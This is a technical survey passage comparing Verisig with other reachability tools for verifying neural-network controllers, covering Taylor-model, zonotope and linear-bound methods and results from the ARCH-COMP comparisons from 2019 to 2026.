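Most published comparisons between Verisig and other tools are by the developers of one of them. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison that has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019, is more neutral. Verisig took part in 2019 and 2021. By 2026, other tools were verifying sigmoid controllers for plants with up to 12 state variables, often with much simpler approximations of each neuron.

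### Verisig's entries in 2019 and 2021

Three tools attempted five benchmarks in 2019, and all five came with ReLU controllers. Verisig's developers trained tanh replacements for two of them, the cart-pole and adaptive cruise control, and reported no results for the other three. The cart-pole proof covered only half a second.

For cruise control, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that Verisig proved safety when the front vehicle starts between 90 and 91 metres, the follower starts between 10 and 10.5 metres, and each speed varies by 0.05 metres per second. These conditions make up 1/640 of the benchmark's starting set by volume. They add that pieces of similar size could cover the rest. On a ReLU controller for the same plant, Sherlock verified a piece 32 times as large in under 4 seconds. The two networks differ, so these results are not a direct comparison of the tools.

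Verisig entered again in 2021, alongside NNV and JuliaReach, a reachability tool written in the Julia language. It could handle only two of the seven benchmarks because the others had no controller with smooth activations. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, describe a cruise control proof for a piece twice as large as in 2019. (They print the front vehicle's speed range as [32, 30.05], presumably a misprint for [32, 32.05].)

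The second benchmark was TORA, a cart on a spring that a controller steadies by rotating a weight inside it:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 0.1\sin x_3, \qquad \dot x_3 = x_4, \qquad \dot x_4 = u.$$

For the sigmoid controller, Johnson and colleagues attribute Verisig's tight reachable sets to preconditioning and shrink wrapping. NNV returned "unknown" even after its developers shrank the initial set, and JuliaReach reported no result. Johnson and colleagues do not give Verisig's running times or the exact property checked for this controller, so the 2021 entry cannot show how much faster later tools are.

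The organisers declined to rank the tools in either year because the benchmarks were too varied and each team used its own computer. In 2021, Verisig ran on a 40-core server with 755 GB of memory, and JuliaReach ran on a laptop processor with 8 GB. The choice of benchmarks was also a compromise that could favour some tools.

### POLAR and symbolic remainders

POLAR, by Huang and colleagues, is the tool most similar to Taylor-model Verisig, but it originally used the Bernstein polynomials described earlier. Its successor, *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron, substitutes the incoming Taylor model into both, and keeps the result with the smaller remainder.

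Wang and colleagues choose between the polynomials after the substitution because the one with the smaller error does not always give the better result. In their example, the sigmoid's input already has an error of ±0.1. The Taylor polynomial $0.5 + 0.25x - 0.0208x^3$ approximates the sigmoid with a smaller guaranteed error than $0.5 + 0.2486x - 0.0046x^3$, but its steeper slope passes on more of the input's error. They report remainders of about ±0.047 for the Taylor polynomial and ±0.025 for the other. Taylor-model arithmetic gives only about ±0.026 for the Taylor polynomial, so the effect is real but much smaller than they report.

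The more important difference from Verisig is how POLAR handles inherited errors. If $W$ contains a layer's weights and the diagonal matrix $Q$ the linear coefficients of its neurons' polynomials, an incoming error $e$ becomes $QWe$ plus smaller nonlinear terms. The published Verisig 2.0 algorithm encloses this error in a box at every layer. POLAR instead keeps $e$ symbolic, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan do for differential equations, and computes an interval only after multiplying the layers' matrices together:

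$$Q_i W_i \cdots Q_2 W_2\, Q_1 W_1\, e.$$

Suppose every layer has

$$QW = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and each of the two incoming errors is at most 0.01. A new box after every layer always has sides of ±0.01. But applying this matrix twice simply halves both errors, so after ten layers the true bound is $0.01/2^5$, or about ±0.0003. Symbolic remainders find this smaller bound.

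However, the nonlinear terms still go through interval arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues note that computation grows quadratically rather than linearly with the number of layers.

According to Huang and colleagues, basic Taylor-model arithmetic produces remainders of about $10^{23}$ in the first hidden layer of the small sigmoid network they use to motivate their method. Verisig's neuron approximation would not produce an error that large. The sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 1/8 in absolute value, so a second-order expansion over an interval of half-width $r$ is off by at most $r^3/48$. In the example network $r$ is below 10, so the approximation error is at most about 20. That is still useless for a proof, while Huang and colleagues' Bernstein version ends with a remainder of ±0.132 for the whole network.

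### Zonotopes joined to Taylor models

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, a combination introduced by Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe. A zonotope is a set of the form

$$c + \varepsilon_1 g_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_m g_m, \qquad \varepsilon_j \in [-1, 1],$$

with a fixed centre $c$ and fixed vectors $g_j$. A weighted sum of neurons turns one zonotope exactly into another, so only the activation functions cause error.

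The standard way to put a sigmoid through a zonotope is to enclose it between two parallel lines. Let $\lambda$ be the smaller of the sigmoid's slopes at the two ends of the pre-activation interval. The sigmoid is at least this steep everywhere in between, so $\sigma(z) - \lambda z$ never decreases and takes its extreme values at the ends. For the neuron with $z \in [0.9, 1.4]$ used in earlier sections, this gives

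$$\sigma(z) \in 0.574 + 0.159\,z + [-0.006, 0.006].$$

The neuron's output is then a scaled and shifted copy of its input plus one new term, $0.006\,\varepsilon$.

Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope can take almost no computation. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach's 2026 settings used Taylor models that were only linear in the starting state. Such a model becomes a zonotope when each remainder gets its own $\varepsilon$. Converting back is harder because a network adds many new terms and the plant's Taylor models have only a few variables to represent them.

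CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved because the $\varepsilon_j$ can also appear in products and powers. CORA can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons when the result is too loose.

### Linear bounds joined to Flow\*

CROWN-Reach, developed at the University of Illinois, still uses Flow\* for the plant but replaces the network analysis with linear bounds. These bounds need not be parallel. The sigmoid curves downwards for positive $z$, so on $[0.9, 1.4]$ it lies above the straight line between its endpoints and below its tangent at the midpoint:

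$$0.711 + 0.182\,(z - 0.9) \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; 0.760 + 0.183\,(z - 1.15).$$

CROWN-Reach combines such bounds across all layers into two linear functions of the network's inputs, one below the control command and one above it. Flow\* describes those inputs by Taylor models, so substituting these models into the two functions bounds the command in terms of the starting state. If the result is too loose, the tool splits the starting set and analyses the pieces in parallel.

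The vertical distance between the bounds shows how much accuracy the simpler shapes give up for this neuron:

| Enclosure of $\sigma(z)$ on $[0.9, 1.4]$ | Largest width |
|---|---|
| Second-order Taylor polynomial with remainder | 0.0002 |
| Chord and tangent | 0.003 |
| Two parallel lines | 0.012 |
| Fixed interval | 0.091 |

Halving the pre-activation interval divides the width by about four for either pair of lines and by eight for the Taylor polynomial, so linear bounds need smaller pieces for the same accuracy.

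### Verisig 2.0 in the 2023 comparison

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on a six-core computer. They adjusted each tool's settings to make the reachable sets similar in size where possible, then compared running times. The table gives times in seconds for some of the tasks with sigmoid or tanh controllers. RINO, which computes with intervals and Taylor series in time, is another tool that requires differentiable activations.

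| Task | State variables | Network | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | JuliaReach | CORA | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 3.1 | 70 | not run | not run | crashed |
| B5 | 3 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 4.2 | 74 | unknown | 1.2, doubtful | 2.7 |
| TORA | 4 | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 0.5 | 24 | 19.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 5 | tanh, 2 × 64 | 46 | unknown | 37 | 34 | crashed |
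| Cruise control | 6 | tanh, 3 × 20 | 2.8 | 1,980 | unknown | 3.7 | 10 |
| Attitude control | 6 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 8.6 | unknown | 20 | 1.9 | 121 |
| Large quadrotor | 12 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 529 | unknown | unknown | invalid sets | crashed |

POLAR-Express proved or disproved the property for all 18 sigmoid and tanh controllers, and Verisig 2.0 did so for 14. For one of these, the quadrotor with eight possible commands, POLAR-Express took 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 961 seconds.

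On the plants with few state variables, Wang and colleagues found that the two tools computed almost the same reachable sets, so Verisig's approximation was accurate enough there and its disadvantage was speed. On the larger plants, Verisig's sets were much looser, or its analysis stopped after fewer control steps. On the 12-variable quadrotor, it failed during the first control step, after about five hours.

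Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express, ran all the tools themselves, and a few of the results should be read with caution. For both B4 networks and the sigmoid network of B5, POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 found the property to be false, although Ivanov and colleagues had reported proofs for all three in 2021. The targets or networks had presumably changed in between, since two tools are unlikely to make the same error. Wang and colleagues also found that CORA's reachable sets for the large quadrotor did not contain the simulated trajectories, so the sets were not valid overapproximations. On B5, CORA's sets and even its simulations differed from those of the other tools.

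NNV settled none of these tasks. A simple combination of Flow\* with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for networks on their own, settled only B4. It passed only the range of the control command to the plant, which lost the command's dependence on the state. For the sigmoid TORA controller, it returned "unknown" after 218 seconds. CROWN-Reach comes from the same family of network verifiers but keeps that dependence, and in 2026 it verified a very similar task in 7 seconds. This is what one would expect if losing the dependence was the main problem, though other improvements may have contributed.

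### Neurons and state variables

In the original Verisig, the automaton's dimension grows with the width of the network's layers, but not with their number. This growth is one objection to Verisig's encoding, but it does not occur in Taylor-model Verisig or Verisig 2.0, because Flow\* no longer integrates any variables for the neurons.

The 2023 results suggest that the plant limits Verisig 2.0 more than the size of the network does. The tool finished in 74 seconds on a plant with three state variables and a network with three layers of 100 neurons, but it failed on the plants with six and twelve state variables, even with only 64 neurons per layer. Cruise control also has six state variables, but its network is small and its dynamics are simpler.

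### The tools and results of 2026

CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in 2026. There were 12 benchmarks, several with more than one variant. CORA verified 14 variants, falsified 7 and returned "unknown" for 2. CROWN-Reach also verified 14 and falsified 7, with 1 unknown. JuliaReach verified 11 and falsified 4, with 2 unknown. The results table for immrax lists 4 as verified and 2 as falsified.

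All four tools ran on the same server, so their times are easier to compare than those from 2019 and 2021. However, immrax solved a different problem because it assumes that the network updates the command continuously instead of once per sample. This changed the result for the single pendulum. The other three tools verified it, but immrax found a violation because the continuously updated controller brings the pendulum into the safe range too late.

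Four benchmarks had controllers with sigmoid or tanh hidden layers. Times are again in seconds.

| Task | Network | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax, continuous control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Attitude control | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | tanh, 2 × 256 | unknown | no result | unknown | no result |

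In TORA, each state variable starts in a range 0.02 or 0.03 wide, and the cart has to reach a target region within ten control periods (5 seconds). Wang and colleagues used the same target and number of periods in 2023, and Verisig 2.0 took 24 seconds in their test. But the computers were different, and the networks may have been too, because Sasaki and colleagues describe a tanh output layer while Wang and colleagues list only sigmoid neurons.

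JuliaReach's time for TORA also fell from 19.5 seconds in 2023 to 0.15 seconds in 2026. Much of this drop may come from how the time was measured. Julia compiles code when it first runs, which can take far longer than a small analysis. By default, JuliaReach ran each analysis twice and reported only the second run. Wang and colleagues timed the first run instead.

A second TORA controller appears in the results as "tanh", with times from 0.04 seconds for immrax to 5.9 seconds for CROWN-Reach. The benchmark description lists sigmoid hidden layers for it, but the CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach entries list it as a ReLU/tanh controller. If it does have ReLU layers, Verisig could not analyse it.

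In the attitude control problem, a rotating rigid body must avoid an unsafe set of orientations and rotation rates for 3 seconds. For immrax, the results table marks the property as falsified, but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

The quadrotor shows the drawback of linear bounds most clearly. Its position and velocity can each start up to 0.4 away from zero along three axes, and its altitude must settle within 0.06 of 1 by the end of 5 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided this starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA needed 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. CORA had produced invalid quadrotor sets in 2023, so CROWN-Reach's matching result, obtained by a different method, is useful confirmation.

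In 2026, no tool verified spacecraft docking, where the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. The version verified in 2023 was easier, with a smaller network and starting positions that varied by at most 2 metres along each axis, compared with 36 metres in 2026. JuliaReach did find a proof for the 2026 version when the range of starting velocities was halved.

Progress on these benchmarks had slowed. Sasaki and colleagues found the verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025, and the main improvement was a faster JuliaReach. The organisers noted in 2019, 2021 and 2026 that no network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

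### Verisig in 2025 and 2026

Verisig did not take part in the comparison in 2025 or 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the four tools of 2026 plus NNV, and mentions Verisig only as an earlier participant. Absence is weak evidence about a tool's abilities, since participation is voluntary and requires work from the developers. But no ARCH-COMP result compares Verisig 2.0 with current versions of its rivals on the shared server.

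Le and colleagues extended Verisig in 2026 with a variant of shrink wrapping that addresses one of the weaknesses Verisig 2.0 showed on plants with many state variables.
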